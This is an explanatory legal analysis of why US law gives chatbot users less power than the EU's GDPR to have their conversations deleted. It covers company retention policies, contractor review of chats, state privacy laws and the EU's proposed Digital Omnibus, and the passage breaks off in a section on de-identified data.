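# Why US law gives users less power than EU law to make chatbot companies delete their conversations

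## What chatbot companies keep and how a user can try to have it deleted

Commercial chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude use a large language model to answer people's requests with text. Each request is called a prompt, and the company's stored record of prompts and answers is called a chat log. People type health worries, work documents and other people's secrets into prompts, and the companies keep much of this. Retention is how long a company keeps such data, including any time after the user presses delete.

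The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, covers nearly all handling of personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. It requires a company to have one of six legal reasons to use such data, and it gives people a right to have the data erased. The United States has no general federal law of this kind. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) took effect in 2020, and King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, counted 19 more states that had since passed consumer privacy laws, with California's still the broadest. People in the remaining states depend on a few federal statutes for particular kinds of data, such as hospital records, and on whatever each company promises in its terms.

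### The copies one prompt leaves

Suppose someone with a free ChatGPT account uploads a photo of a prescription, asks whether the drug could explain a rash, and deletes the chat the next day. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the chat disappears from the account at once, and nobody, including OpenAI's support staff, can restore it. OpenAI keeps the log on its servers for longer, but schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. Archiving a chat has no effect on retention.

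That schedule has two exceptions. OpenAI keeps a chat for longer when security or legal obligations require it, as when a court ordered it to preserve chats in its lawsuit with the New York Times. The schedule also doesn't cover a chat that OpenAI has already de-identified, by removing the details that tie it to a person, and disconnected from the account. OpenAI sets no time limit on either exception.

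ChatGPT can save uploaded files to a library outside the conversation, and the dialogue for deleting a chat may offer a checkbox for removing them too. If the user unchecks the box, or never sees one, the photo of the prescription stays in the library after the chat is deleted.

ChatGPT may also have saved a memory from the chat, a short note such as "takes medication for high blood pressure" that shapes later answers. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that saved memories are stored separately from chat history and that deleting a chat does not automatically delete them, so a memory can last until the user finds and deletes it too. OpenAI may then keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. If the user switches off the setting that lets ChatGPT make inferences from past chats, OpenAI schedules those inferences for deletion within 30 days but keeps the chats.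 The option labelled "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up and does not delete the information. To remove the blood-pressure medication altogether, the user has to delete the memory, every chat that mentions it and the file, and disconnect any linked app, such as Gmail, that holds the same information.

Microsoft's Copilot also treats saved memories and inferences from chat history differently. If a user switches off saved memories, Copilot keeps the existing ones until the user deletes them, but it deletes inferences from chat history 30 days after the user turns that setting off. By contrast, deleting a chat in Google's Gemini also stops Gemini from personalising its answers with information from that chat, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

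Pressing thumbs up or thumbs down creates another copy of the conversation, often one that is kept for a long time. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says that the entire conversation behind a rating may be used for training, even if the user has opted out of training. When a user with chat saving switched off sends feedback to Google, the company collects the last 24 hours of that user's chats, including any files in them, and keeps what its reviewers have looked at for up to three years. Anthropic keeps feedback for five years, according to its *How long do you store my data?*, but removes an ordinary Claude chat from its storage within 30 days after the user deletes it.

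When Anthropic's automated filters flag a chat as a breach of its usage policy, the company may keep the prompts and answers for up to two years and the filters' scores for up to seven, even if the user deletes the chat. Backups can also delay deletion. For business customers, OpenAI's backups may hold a deleted library file for up to 30 extra days.

The copies of chats that companies set aside for training are the hardest for users to track. OpenAI trains on the chats of its Free, Plus and Pro users unless they turn off "Improve the model for everyone". Anthropic may keep de-identified chats in its training pipeline for up to five years if the user allows training. It promises not to train future models on a deleted chat, but the chat remains in any training run already under way and in models already trained. Anthropic does not say whether deleting a chat removes the de-identified text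 from the pipeline or only bars its use.

### Retention periods in late 2026

Business accounts have different terms. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* covers firms that use Claude at work or build on its programming interface (API). OpenAI lets administrators of a business workspace choose how long to keep chats, and its entry in Slack's app directory lists a minimum of 90 days. Administrators at Microsoft's business customers set retention policies in Purview, a compliance tool.

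| Company | Consumer chats | Business chats |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Administrators choose, minimum 90 days; deleted chats go within 30 days |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; de-identified copies up to 5 years if the user allows training; flagged chats up to 2 years | API: 30 days from receipt. Claude for Work: until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days. Flagged chats up to 2 years |
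| Google | 18 months by default (user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit); temporary chats 72 hours; chats read by reviewers up to 3 years | Separate terms for work and school accounts |
| Meta | No fixed limit in the policies that King and colleagues read in 2025 | Outside the scope of that audit |
| Microsoft | Older Copilot app: 18 months by default. Updated app, since August 2026: no period in its description of the privacy controls | Administrators choose |

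Exceptions for law and security apply almost everywhere, so the periods in the table are what a user can expect when no exception applies. Businesses benefit mainly from limits on training. OpenAI does not train on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces unless the customer chooses to share it. A firm that uses Anthropic's API can also negotiate an agreement under which Anthropic retains nothing, which Claude's consumer page does not offer. An employee may still have less control than a private user. Employees cannot delete a ChatGPT workspace account without going to their employer, and Microsoft lets a firm's administrators search the staff's stored chats.

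### What the companies' policies disclose

In September 2025, King and colleagues at Stanford University published an audit of the privacy policies of six US chatbot developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, these companies together had nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. For each company, the researchers collected the main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025 and the more specialised policies it linked to. They then opened a new account with each chatbot and collected the documents they found during sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand, using categories from the CCPA and some from the GDPR, and a second person checked each coding.

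Their main finding was that all six companies train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chat window of its Nova chatbot. The finding covers Anthropic only because the company announced a policy change shortly before the paper came out. The finding is also dated, because Microsoft now states that it does not use prompts, answers or files from the updated Copilot app to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind its products.

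The paper's text and summary table differ on retention. According to the text, every developer appears to keep some chat data indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks, but the table marks only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as doing so. The table fits the companies' current figures better. Anthropic and Google set maximum periods of two to seven years for most of their long-lived copies. But both reserve the right to keep some data longer for legal or security reasons, and could keep a lot of data for a long time if they interpreted those reasons broadly. Meta's wording was looser than its rivals'. It kept information "as long as we need it" to provide its products, comply with the law or protect its own or others' interests.

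An audit of company policies is limited because it relies on what companies write about themselves. King and colleagues could not look inside the companies' systems, and the policies gave no details of how developers store and process chats. The researchers could not tell when, or whether, a company separates a chat from the identity of the person who wrote it. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. The researchers acknowledge that other companies may do the same without mentioning it. A company may also fail to do what its policy says.

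The documents are also hard for users to understand. Understanding OpenAI's practices required reading six of them. Most companies email their customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the secondary policies, which contain many of the details on chats. Earlier research that King and colleagues cite found that consumers rarely read privacy policies and often misunderstand them. A user who presses delete has probably never come across the exceptions for flagged chats, feedback and de-identified text.

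### People who read the chats

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers, under the codename Project Lily. According to Constantin's (2026) *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, the contractors do not see usernames, but they can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes reveals what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. OpenAI first runs a filter to remove personal information, but says the filter makes mistakes and can miss uncommon identifiers. A contractor who opened the chat about the rash would not see a name, but might see the drug, the town and a list of the user's other worries.

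OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it had told users about this, but pointed to a help page after the article was published. OpenAI currently says its staff and outside service providers may look at chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters, or improve its models. Opting out of training rules out only the last of these reasons.

Other companies also use human reviewers. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that people review the chats of users who turn on the relevant setting, after it removes account identifiers. Google tells Gemini users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Microsoft doesn't let users of the older Copilot app opt out of human review because it says it needs people to investigate suspected breaches of its rules. Business Insider reported in 2025 that contractors for Meta routinely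 saw information that identified users, and its journalists were able to identify at least one user, as King and colleagues recount.

Removing names from chats may protect users' privacy from reviewers, but it can also keep users from deleting those chats. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to an outside reviewer, then keeps the reviewed copy for up to three years. Deleting account activity doesn't delete this copy because it is no longer linked to the account. To have it deleted, the user would have to persuade Google that the anonymous chat was theirs.

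EU law gives users some help here. Constantin points to *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on the duty to tell people what will happen to their data. That duty falls on the controller, the body that decides why and how to use personal data. The court held that the controller must tell people before it passes their data on, whether or not the recipient could identify them. On that reading, OpenAI owed its European users an explanation when it collected their chats, however well its filter works. The ruling is about notice, though, so it doesn't by itself get a reviewer's copy erased.

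### Recourse, and the case that Americans have less of it

A company chooses whether to offer a delete button and sets the terms for using it. Recourse, by contrast, means the ways a user can make a company act, which are a request the company must answer, a complaint to a regulator, or a lawsuit.

Anyone can send OpenAI a privacy request through its online portal or by email. If the company refuses, the sender's options depend on where they live. Someone in Germany can rely on the GDPR's right to erasure, complain to a data protection authority (the independent regulator that each EU country must have) and go to court. A Californian has a right to delete under the CCPA and can complain to state officials. In a state with no general privacy law, the user depends on the company's promises and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. The FTC can act against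 a company that does not follow its own published privacy practices, but it chooses its own cases and does not have to do anything for a person who complains.

Google's Gemini is an example of the difference. Google Ireland Limited provides it in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and Google LLC provides it everywhere else. EU and UK data protection laws require Google to justify each use of a chat, and its privacy notice explains each justification to users covered by those laws, while other users get a list of purposes.

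The argument that US law leaves users with less power over their chats has five premises:

1. US companies need no reason to keep a chat. No general federal law makes a company justify holding on to a conversation. The CCPA does contain principles that limit how much data a company collects and what it does with it, so the premise is weaker in California than elsewhere.
2. Deletion rights are partial. They exist in some states and not in others, and they come with exclusions, including one in most state laws for de-identified data.
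3. A company can change the promises in its terms. In 2025 Anthropic introduced the five-year retention period for users who allow training, where 30 days had been the rule.
4. Few users can sue. Most state privacy laws leave enforcement to officials, federal courts require proof of a concrete injury, and many companies' terms send disputes to a private arbitrator.
5. Regulators do not fill the gap. By the time of the Stanford audit the FTC had made three companies delete data and algorithms built on improperly used personal information, but it had taken no privacy action against a large developer of language models.

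None of the five has to hold without exception, but a serious failure in one would weaken the argument. If a state's deletion right covered every copy of a chat, its residents would have much of what Europeans have, at least on paper. If the FTC strictly enforced privacy promises, a written promise might be worth almost as much as a right, for as long as the company left it in place. The argument also depends on companies complying when users invoke the GDPR. A right to erasure is worth less if the company can claim an exception or the regulator takes years to decide the complaint.

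## Whether a company needs a legal reason to keep a conversation

In the EU, a company may store a user's conversation only if it has one of the six legal bases listed in Article 6 of the GDPR. In the US, the company may store it unless a particular rule forbids it. A European who objects can therefore demand the company's legal basis, while an American must first find a rule that the company has broken.

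### Legal bases for what a company does with a chat

The GDPR counts storage as use, so a company needs a legal basis to keep even a log that nobody opens. The six legal bases are consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task and a legitimate interest. Legitimate interest lets a company act without consent unless the person's rights outweigh the company's interest.

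Article 5 sets limits that apply whichever basis the company claims. The company must specify its purposes when it collects data, and it may not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. It may collect only the data those purposes require, and may keep the data in a form that identifies people only as long as the purposes require. It must also be able to prove that it follows these rules. Under Article 13 it must tell people how long it will keep their data, or at least how it decides. Under guidelines that EU regulators adopted in 2018, it isn't enough for a company to state that it keeps data as long as its legitimate purposes require. King and colleagues found similar wording in Meta's US policies.

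A company that uses one chat in several ways needs a legal basis for each use. When someone uploads a photo of a prescription and asks about a rash, the contract basis covers answering the question. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about how Facebook combined data from different services, the EU's Court of Justice held that this basis covers only uses that are objectively indispensable to what the contract offers the user. Running the photo through the model passes that test, and so does keeping the log while the user wants a chat history, because the history is part of the service.

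Once the user deletes a chat, the contract no longer justifies keeping it. For the 30 days or so that the chat stays on its servers, the company can claim a legitimate interest in removing copies in an orderly way and in catching abuse. Chats kept with no end date, such as those OpenAI holds for security reasons, are harder to reconcile with Article 5 of the GDPR.

Companies also rely mostly on legitimate interest to check chats for abuse. They can claim a legal obligation instead only when EU or member-state law requires them to keep or hand over a chat. A US court order to preserve Europeans' chats does not qualify by itself.

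It is harder to justify keeping a conversation that contains someone else's secrets, such as a friend's diagnosis. The GDPR exempts the user because it does not apply to purely personal activity, but it does not exempt the company. The company has no contract with the friend, so it has to rely on legitimate interest, even though the friend probably doesn't know that the chat exists.

A company cannot rely on its contract with users to justify training either, since users who opt out of training still get answers. That leaves consent or legitimate interest. Consent under the GDPR must be an active choice that the person can withdraw at any time. The Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that a box ticked in advance is not enough, so a training setting that is on by default would not count as consent. OpenAI relies on legitimate interest in its privacy policy for European users.

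### The legitimate-interest test applied to training

In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national data protection authorities agree on how to interpret the GDPR, explained how the test works for AI models. The test has three steps, and the company has to pass all of them.

Under EU law, a company that relies on "legitimate interests" to keep a conversation must have an interest that is lawful, precisely stated and real. Improving a chatbot qualifies. In 2024 the Court of Justice accepted that even a purely commercial interest can be legitimate, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors.

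The use must also be necessary, meaning that the company has no less intrusive way to reach the same aim. OpenAI would have to explain why it could not use fewer chats, only the chats of users who had agreed, or text without personal details. It already leaves out business customers' chats unless they choose to share them, so it can evidently do without some data. It could reply that office documents are a poor substitute for the questions people ask at home.

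The last step is to weigh the company's interest against the person's. Under the EDPB's opinion, the balance depends partly on what people can reasonably expect, how sensitive the data is and what the company has done to limit the harm. An opt-out switch and a filter for personal details help the company's case. But the rash chat is about health, training is on by default, and few users read the policy that explains it. A company has a fair case if it announces training prominently and makes the switch easy to find, but a poor one if it hides the switch.

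The closest court ruling is from May 2025, when the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on posts that adults had made public on Facebook and Instagram. The court accepted legitimate interest as the basis. It ruled in urgent proceedings, and its reasoning gives less support to training on chats, because someone who asks a chatbot about a rash has not made the question public.

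Even when a company passes the test, Article 21 gives the person a right to object based on their own situation. The company must then stop processing the data, unless it shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests or needs the data for a legal claim.

### Health and other sensitive data

Article 9 forbids the use of certain kinds of data, such as data on health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion, political opinions and ethnic origin, unless one of its own exceptions applies. The company also needs a legal basis under Article 6. The exceptions do not include a contract or a legitimate interest. Explicit consent is the exception that best fits a chatbot. Another covers data that the person has clearly made public, which does not include a private chat.

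This is a problem even for the answer about the rash. The user obviously wants the chatbot to consider the prescription, but typing a question is not explicit consent to the use of health data. The company could ask for that consent before the first medical question. Training is harder to justify, because health details turn up in ordinary chats not labelled as medical. In the Facebook case, the Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item. If regulators applied that strictly to chat logs, companies could train on almost none of them without explicit consent.

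The friend's diagnosis is worse still for the company, because the friend has consented to nothing.

### US federal statutes and an adult's chat

Congress has passed statutes that protect particular kinds of data or data held by particular industries, and an adult user might hope to rely on four of them.

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) applies to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, the clearinghouses that process medical bills, and contractors that handle patients' data for any of them. Its protection depends on who holds the data. If a hospital buys a chatbot for its doctors, HIPAA protects the patient notes that the vendor receives as a contractor, but if a patient downloads those notes and pastes them into a consumer chatbot, HIPAA does not protect that copy. Even where HIPAA applies, it does not help much with deletion, because it gives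 patients a right to see their records and ask for corrections but no right to have them erased.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) comes closest to the GDPR. It applies to online services that are aimed at children under 13 or that actually know a user is under 13. These services need a parent's consent before they collect a child's personal information, and the parent can later have the information deleted and refuse further collection. They may keep the information only as long as they reasonably need it for the purpose they collected it for, and the FTC's rule has expressly banned indefinite retention since it was amended in 2025. A general chatbot is not aimed at children, so a parent may first have to tell the company that their child is under 13. COPPA's deletion right does not cover the chats of users aged 13 or older, including adults.

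The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers companies that assemble information about people for others to use in decisions about credit, insurance or jobs. A chatbot company collects chats to answer them and improve its product, so the Act doesn't apply. It could apply if the company sold lenders profiles drawn from people's chats. Even then, the Act mainly limits what a company may report. Most negative items must drop out of a credit report after seven years, but the Act sets no similar deadline for deleting them from the company's files.

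The Stored Communications Act of 1986 does not stop a company from keeping a chat to itself, even if the Act applies to chatbots. It stops providers of email and online storage from disclosing the contents of customers' messages to others, with exceptions, and regulates how the police can obtain them. How far it covers chatbots is uncertain, because its protection for online processing services excludes a provider that has permission to look at the contents for other purposes. Most chatbot companies take that permission when they reserve the right to train on chats. The Act can also prolong retention, since the police can tell a provider to preserve the records it has for 90 days and can renew the request once for another 90.

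Congress can limit how long companies keep adults' data, and it has done so for video rentals. It passed the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 after a newspaper published a list of films that the Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork had rented. The act requires video rental businesses to destroy records that identify a customer no later than a year after the business stops needing them. No federal storage limit covers what adults tell a chatbot about their health.

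### States that require a reason

Some states have come closer to the European default. Most general state privacy laws, which cover consumer data across industries, limit companies to data that is reasonably necessary for the purposes they have disclosed. This limit is weak because the company chooses which purposes to disclose. If its policy mentions improving its models, it has disclosed training as a purpose. Most of these laws also require consent to use sensitive data, including health diagnoses, which narrows the gap with Article 9.

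California's rule is stricter. Under the CCPA, a company must state how long it intends to keep each category of data, or the criteria it uses to decide, and may keep the data only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose it disclosed. State regulations add that the purpose must fit what the consumer would reasonably expect, much like the last step of the legitimate-interest test. A Californian challenging a chatbot company's retention therefore has an argument similar to a European's, although the company does not have to name a legal basis before it starts keeping conversations.

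Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which applies to data handling from April 2026, limits collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide or maintain a specific product or service the consumer has requested, rather than a purpose the company chooses. For sensitive data, the company must show that collection or use is strictly necessary for that product or service, even if the consumer consents. On this point Maryland's law is stricter than the GDPR, which would accept explicit consent.

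The rule has two weaknesses for chats. The general limit applies to collection, and a company can truthfully say that it collected the question about the rash to answer it. The limit on sensitive data also covers use, but Maryland defines consumer health data as data that a company uses to identify someone's health status. A company could argue that it stores millions of chats without trying to identify anyone's health status. That argument is much weaker for a saved memory such as "takes medication for high blood pressure", which exists to record the user's health.

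Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers health information, including information held by companies outside HIPAA. A company needs consent to collect such data unless it needs the data to provide something the consumer has requested, and it needs separate consent to share it. Companies therefore mostly do need a legal reason to keep a Washington resident's health questions. In states with no general privacy law, neither federal nor state statutes generally make a company justify keeping an adult's chat.

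### How the EU may loosen its own rule

The EU may soon make it easier for companies to justify using personal data for AI. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, presented the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. A new Article 88c would recognise developing and operating AI as a legitimate interest, according to Inside Privacy, the blog of the law firm Covington. Companies would still have to show that using the data is necessary and weigh their interest against people's rights. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, the Commission expected this test to favour companies more easily when training benefits society, for example by making a product more secure or accessible.

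The member states then had to agree on a position in the Council of the EU. In April 2026 they opposed the new article, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. Denmark complained in the Council's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that without the article there was little real simplification left for AI. By September, under Ireland's chairmanship, the article was back in the draft, now as Article 88bis. The Council adopted its position on 21 October 2026, in document ST-14756-2026. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the position kept the Commission's idea for AI but changed other parts.

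| Subject | GDPR now | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Any information about an identified or identifiable person | Excludes data that its holder has no reasonable means of linking to a person | Unchanged, but a new Article 25a on pseudonymised data |
| Legal basis for training AI | Legitimate interest, if the company passes the test | Legitimate interest, named in the law | Legitimate interest, named in the law |
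| Right to object to AI uses | Company can refuse on compelling grounds | Unconditional | Existing right under Article 21 |
| Sensitive data in training sets | Only under the exceptions in Article 9 | New exception for leftover data, with a duty to remove it | Leftover data only; delete it when found, or keep it out of answers and away from third parties |
| Requests for access to one's data | Company can refuse clearly unfounded or excessive requests | Can also refuse if the person abuses the right for other ends | Easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests |

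Whether the GDPR covers a stored chat depends on the definition of personal data. Google cuts the link between a chat and the user's account before a reviewer reads it. Under the Commission's wording, Google could have argued that it had no reasonable means of identifying the author and that the GDPR no longer applied to its copy. The Council refused to change the definition. Its Article 25a covers pseudonymised data, in which a code or similar substitute replaces identifying details. Such data would not be personal for a third party that could not identify the people in it, but a contractor that handles data on a company's behalf would remain under the GDPR. The GDPR would therefore probably still apply to the contractors who rate ChatGPT conversations, but it might not apply to an outside firm that bought pseudonymised chats.

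#### The dispute over Article 88bis

The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the new article would free companies from having to justify themselves, because it would assume that their interest in AI generally outweighs users' rights. The group warns that the article would cover chats and posts people wrote decades ago, and people who never used an AI product. Cornelißen reads the article more mildly, because it refers to Article 6's legitimate-interest basis, which includes weighing the company's interests against the user's.

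If Cornelißen is right, a company would still have to pass the test, but a regulator who wanted to stop it from training on chats would have to explain why its case differed from the use that lawmakers had expressly approved. That is a smaller change than noyb describes, but it would weaken the European default for training, which is what companies most want to use chats for. Article 5's limits on purpose and storage would then matter more, particularly for old chats that a company collected before it announced any training.

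In a joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, saw no need for the article naming legitimate interest as a basis for AI training. If lawmakers kept it, the regulators wanted more transparency and clearer rules for the weighing of interests and the right to object, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. They also opposed the Commission's new definition of personal data. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White (2026) in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council followed the regulators' position on the definition.

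Some member states also objected. Spain wanted to keep requiring companies to justify their use of real data, and Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR should not single out one technology, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

The Council's stated reasons are economic. Ireland's minister for European affairs, Thomas Byrne, said the changes would cut compliance costs and boost competitiveness while keeping established policy goals. Researchers who favour the article stress legal certainty. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, counts it among the proposal's gains. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research group, argues that the EDPB has already accepted legitimate interest in principle, but so vaguely that companies cannot know whether they comply.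 The complaint is fair, because the result of the current test depends on details such as where a company puts its opt-out switch, though the uncertainty also gives companies a reason to offer one.

#### Rights to object and to obtain access

The Commission proposed a stronger right to object, which would have let people stop a company from using their data for AI without giving a reason. The company could not have refused. The Council replaced this with a reference to Article 21, which lets a company refuse if it has compelling grounds. According to noyb, the reference adds nothing because Article 21 applies anyway. But Cornelißen reports that the right would apply to AI uses whatever their legal basis. Outside direct marketing, the right currently covers only uses based on legitimate interest or a public task, so the text might extend it to uses that a company bases on a contract.

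ChatGPT users can already opt out of training in the settings, so the difference matters most to people without an account. If someone types a friend's diagnosis into a chat and the friend has no account, the friend can only write to the company. Under the Commission's proposal, that letter would have been enough to stop AI uses of the data, if the company could find the data. Under the Council's, the company could still argue that its own grounds were stronger.

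The right of access lets people obtain a copy of their data and learn what a company does with it. It is often the only way to discover copies that a delete button misses. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a patient who wanted evidence against a dentist could demand a free first copy of their medical records without giving a reason. The Commission's proposal would let companies refuse, or charge a fee, when someone abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A user who wanted their chat logs for a lawsuit against the company could face that objection. The Council would also make refusals easier, but Cornelißen notes that its press release doesn't specify by how much.

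According to Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, Uber drivers used access requests to defend their rights at work, and a study for the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the proposal would weaken data protection for all workers in the EU. The proposal could also weaken protection for an employee who wants to know which of their workplace chats an employer has stored.

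In September, Germany proposed going further by cutting people's rights to information, correction and erasure against AI companies, according to noyb's *KI* (2026). It later voted against the Council's position, as did Austria and Estonia, but not to defend users' rights over AI. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), German officials wanted an assessment of the proposal's effects beforehand, and the government thought the text protected trade secrets too weakly.

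#### The Parliament's position in December 2026

None of this is law yet, so the GDPR still applies to chats in its present form. The European Parliament must agree on its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027, before it can negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. Its two lead negotiators disagree. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat from Estonia, said in the autumn that she would accept no compromises on data protection. Aura Salla, from the centre-right European People's Party, called for "a real deregulation agenda" and argued that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows the use of data. Ströbele Romero reports that in October the two were working through more than 1,500 amendments from other members.

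## The right to have data deleted: who has it, what it covers and its exceptions

A company may have a good reason to keep a chat when the user writes it but not a month later. Article 17 of the GDPR and section 1798.105 of the CCPA both let people demand deletion and require the company to respond. The two rights give similar results for text the user typed, but different results when the company has removed the user's name from a copy or when the request comes from someone the user wrote about.

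### Article 17 and section 1798.105 compared

| | GDPR, Article 17 | CCPA, section 1798.105 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | People in the EU, and anyone whose data an EU-based company handles | California residents |
| Which companies | Controllers of any size, including public bodies and charities | Businesses with yearly revenue above $26.6 million, and smaller ones that trade in personal data on a large scale |
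| Which data | All personal data about the person, from any source | Personal information the business collected from the person |
| Need for a reason | One of six grounds | None |
| Deadline | One month, plus two more for complex cases | 45 days, plus 45 more |
| Exceptions | Five | Eight |
| Passing the request on | To every recipient, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | To service providers and contractors, and to anyone who bought the data or received it for targeted advertising |

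Europeans need a legal ground to have their data erased. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists the six grounds in Article 17, and three of them could apply to a chatbot conversation. First, the company may no longer need the data for its original purpose, as with the ordinary log of a conversation the user has deleted. Second, the user may have successfully objected to a use based on legitimate interest, such as training. Third, the company may have used the data unlawfully, which a user could argue if it trained on health details without explicit consent.

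A Californian can ask a company to delete their data without giving a reason, so any dispute is likely to be about the exceptions. Several of the CCPA's eight exceptions fit a chatbot company well. A business may keep data it reasonably needs to provide a service the person requested, to protect security, to fix errors, or for internal uses that match the person's expectations. OpenAI's temporary log of deleted memories, kept for safety and debugging, would probably fall under the exceptions for security and fixing errors.

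Disputes over training are most likely to arise under the internal-use exception. A company could argue that its customers expect training because its policy announces it. The user could reply that nobody who asks for a chat to be deleted expects the company to keep training on it. The user has the stronger argument, because the exception depends on what the consumer expects.

The five exceptions in Article 17 of the GDPR cover free expression, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, research and archives, and legal claims. None of them mentions security or debugging, so a company needs compelling grounds under Article 21 to keep a flagged chat after a European user objects. An AI developer might invoke the research exception, but it applies only if erasure would seriously impair the research, and deleting one person's chats from a set of millions would hardly do that.

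The biggest gap in the CCPA is that its deletion right covers only information that a business "has collected from the consumer", in the text that Greenberg Traurig's *Sec. 5. Consumers' Right to Delete Personal Information* reproduces. Prompts clearly qualify, but the chatbot's answers fit less well because the company generated them. If a user lists symptoms and the chatbot replies that they suggest Crohn's disease, the most revealing sentence in the log did not come from the user. A company that deletes the prompts has little reason to keep the answers, so the gap matters more for inferences that it stores separately. In 2022 California's attorney general concluded that the right to know what a company holds extends to the company's own inferences. A Californian may therefore learn of an inference that the company does not have to delete. The GDPR's *Article 17 Right to erasure ('right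 to be forgotten')* avoids this problem because it covers any personal data "concerning him or her".

EU law also requires companies to pass deletion requests on in more cases. If a user connects an outside app to the chatbot and the company sends it part of a conversation, under the GDPR the company must tell the app's maker about the erasure, and must name the recipients if the user asks. The CCPA does not require the company to tell the app's maker, because the company has neither sold the data nor used it for advertising.

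In the EU and California, someone who uses a chatbot through work usually has to ask their employer to delete their conversations, because the employer decides how the data is used and the chatbot company acts on its behalf. In most other US states, an employee has no deletion right, because the laws there protect people only as consumers.

### The other states

Twenty-three states had passed a general privacy law by December 2026, or 24 with Florida. American Legal Blogger's *U.S. State Privacy Law Landscape Expands to 24 States* (2026) reports the higher total. Francis (2025), in *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*, a report for the US non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, counted 19 at the end of 2025. Four more states passed laws in 2026, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026), but none of these is in force yet. Louisiana's and Oklahoma's take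 effect in January 2027, Alabama's in May 2027 and Vermont's in January 2028.

Florida's status is disputed because most of its law binds only companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue that also earn at least half of it from online advertising, run a voice-controlled smart speaker or operate a very large app store. A Floridian can probably demand deletion from Google, Meta or Amazon, but not from Anthropic.

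By Francis's calculation, about 39 million people live under California's law and 108 million under the 18 others that he counted in 2025. Those 18 laws share a common model, a bill that Washington State debated for years and never passed. Solove (2026), in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, notes that nearly all the state laws include a right to delete. They differ on what it covers:

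- Utah and Iowa cover only data that the consumer provided.
- Virginia, Connecticut and Texas cover data "provided by or obtained about" the consumer, so the source doesn't matter.
- Oregon also expressly covers data that the company derived, which would include a chatbot's inferences.

On this point California, usually the strictest state, gives people less than Virginia does. Most states set the same deadline as California for responding to a deletion request, but Iowa allows 90 days. Many also let users appeal a refusal to the company.

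The exceptions in these laws are broad. Francis counts a provision in Connecticut's law and others like it among the broadest. It lets companies keep data for internal research to develop or improve their products. A chatbot company could cite it to keep a chat for training after the user has asked for deletion. The laws limit such uses to data that is necessary and relevant to the purpose, so the company would still have to explain why it needed that particular chat. But the provision is easier to rely on than California's internal-use exception because it doesn't depend on what the user expects.

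### De-identified and pseudonymous chats

State laws generally exclude de-identified data from the deletion right. Data typically counts as de-identified only if nobody can reasonably link it to an identifiable person. The company must also take measures to keep it that way, publicly promise not to re-identify anyone, and bind every recipient by contract to the same rules. California's definition is almost the same, and its regulations let a business answer a deletion request by de-identifying the data instead of erasing it.

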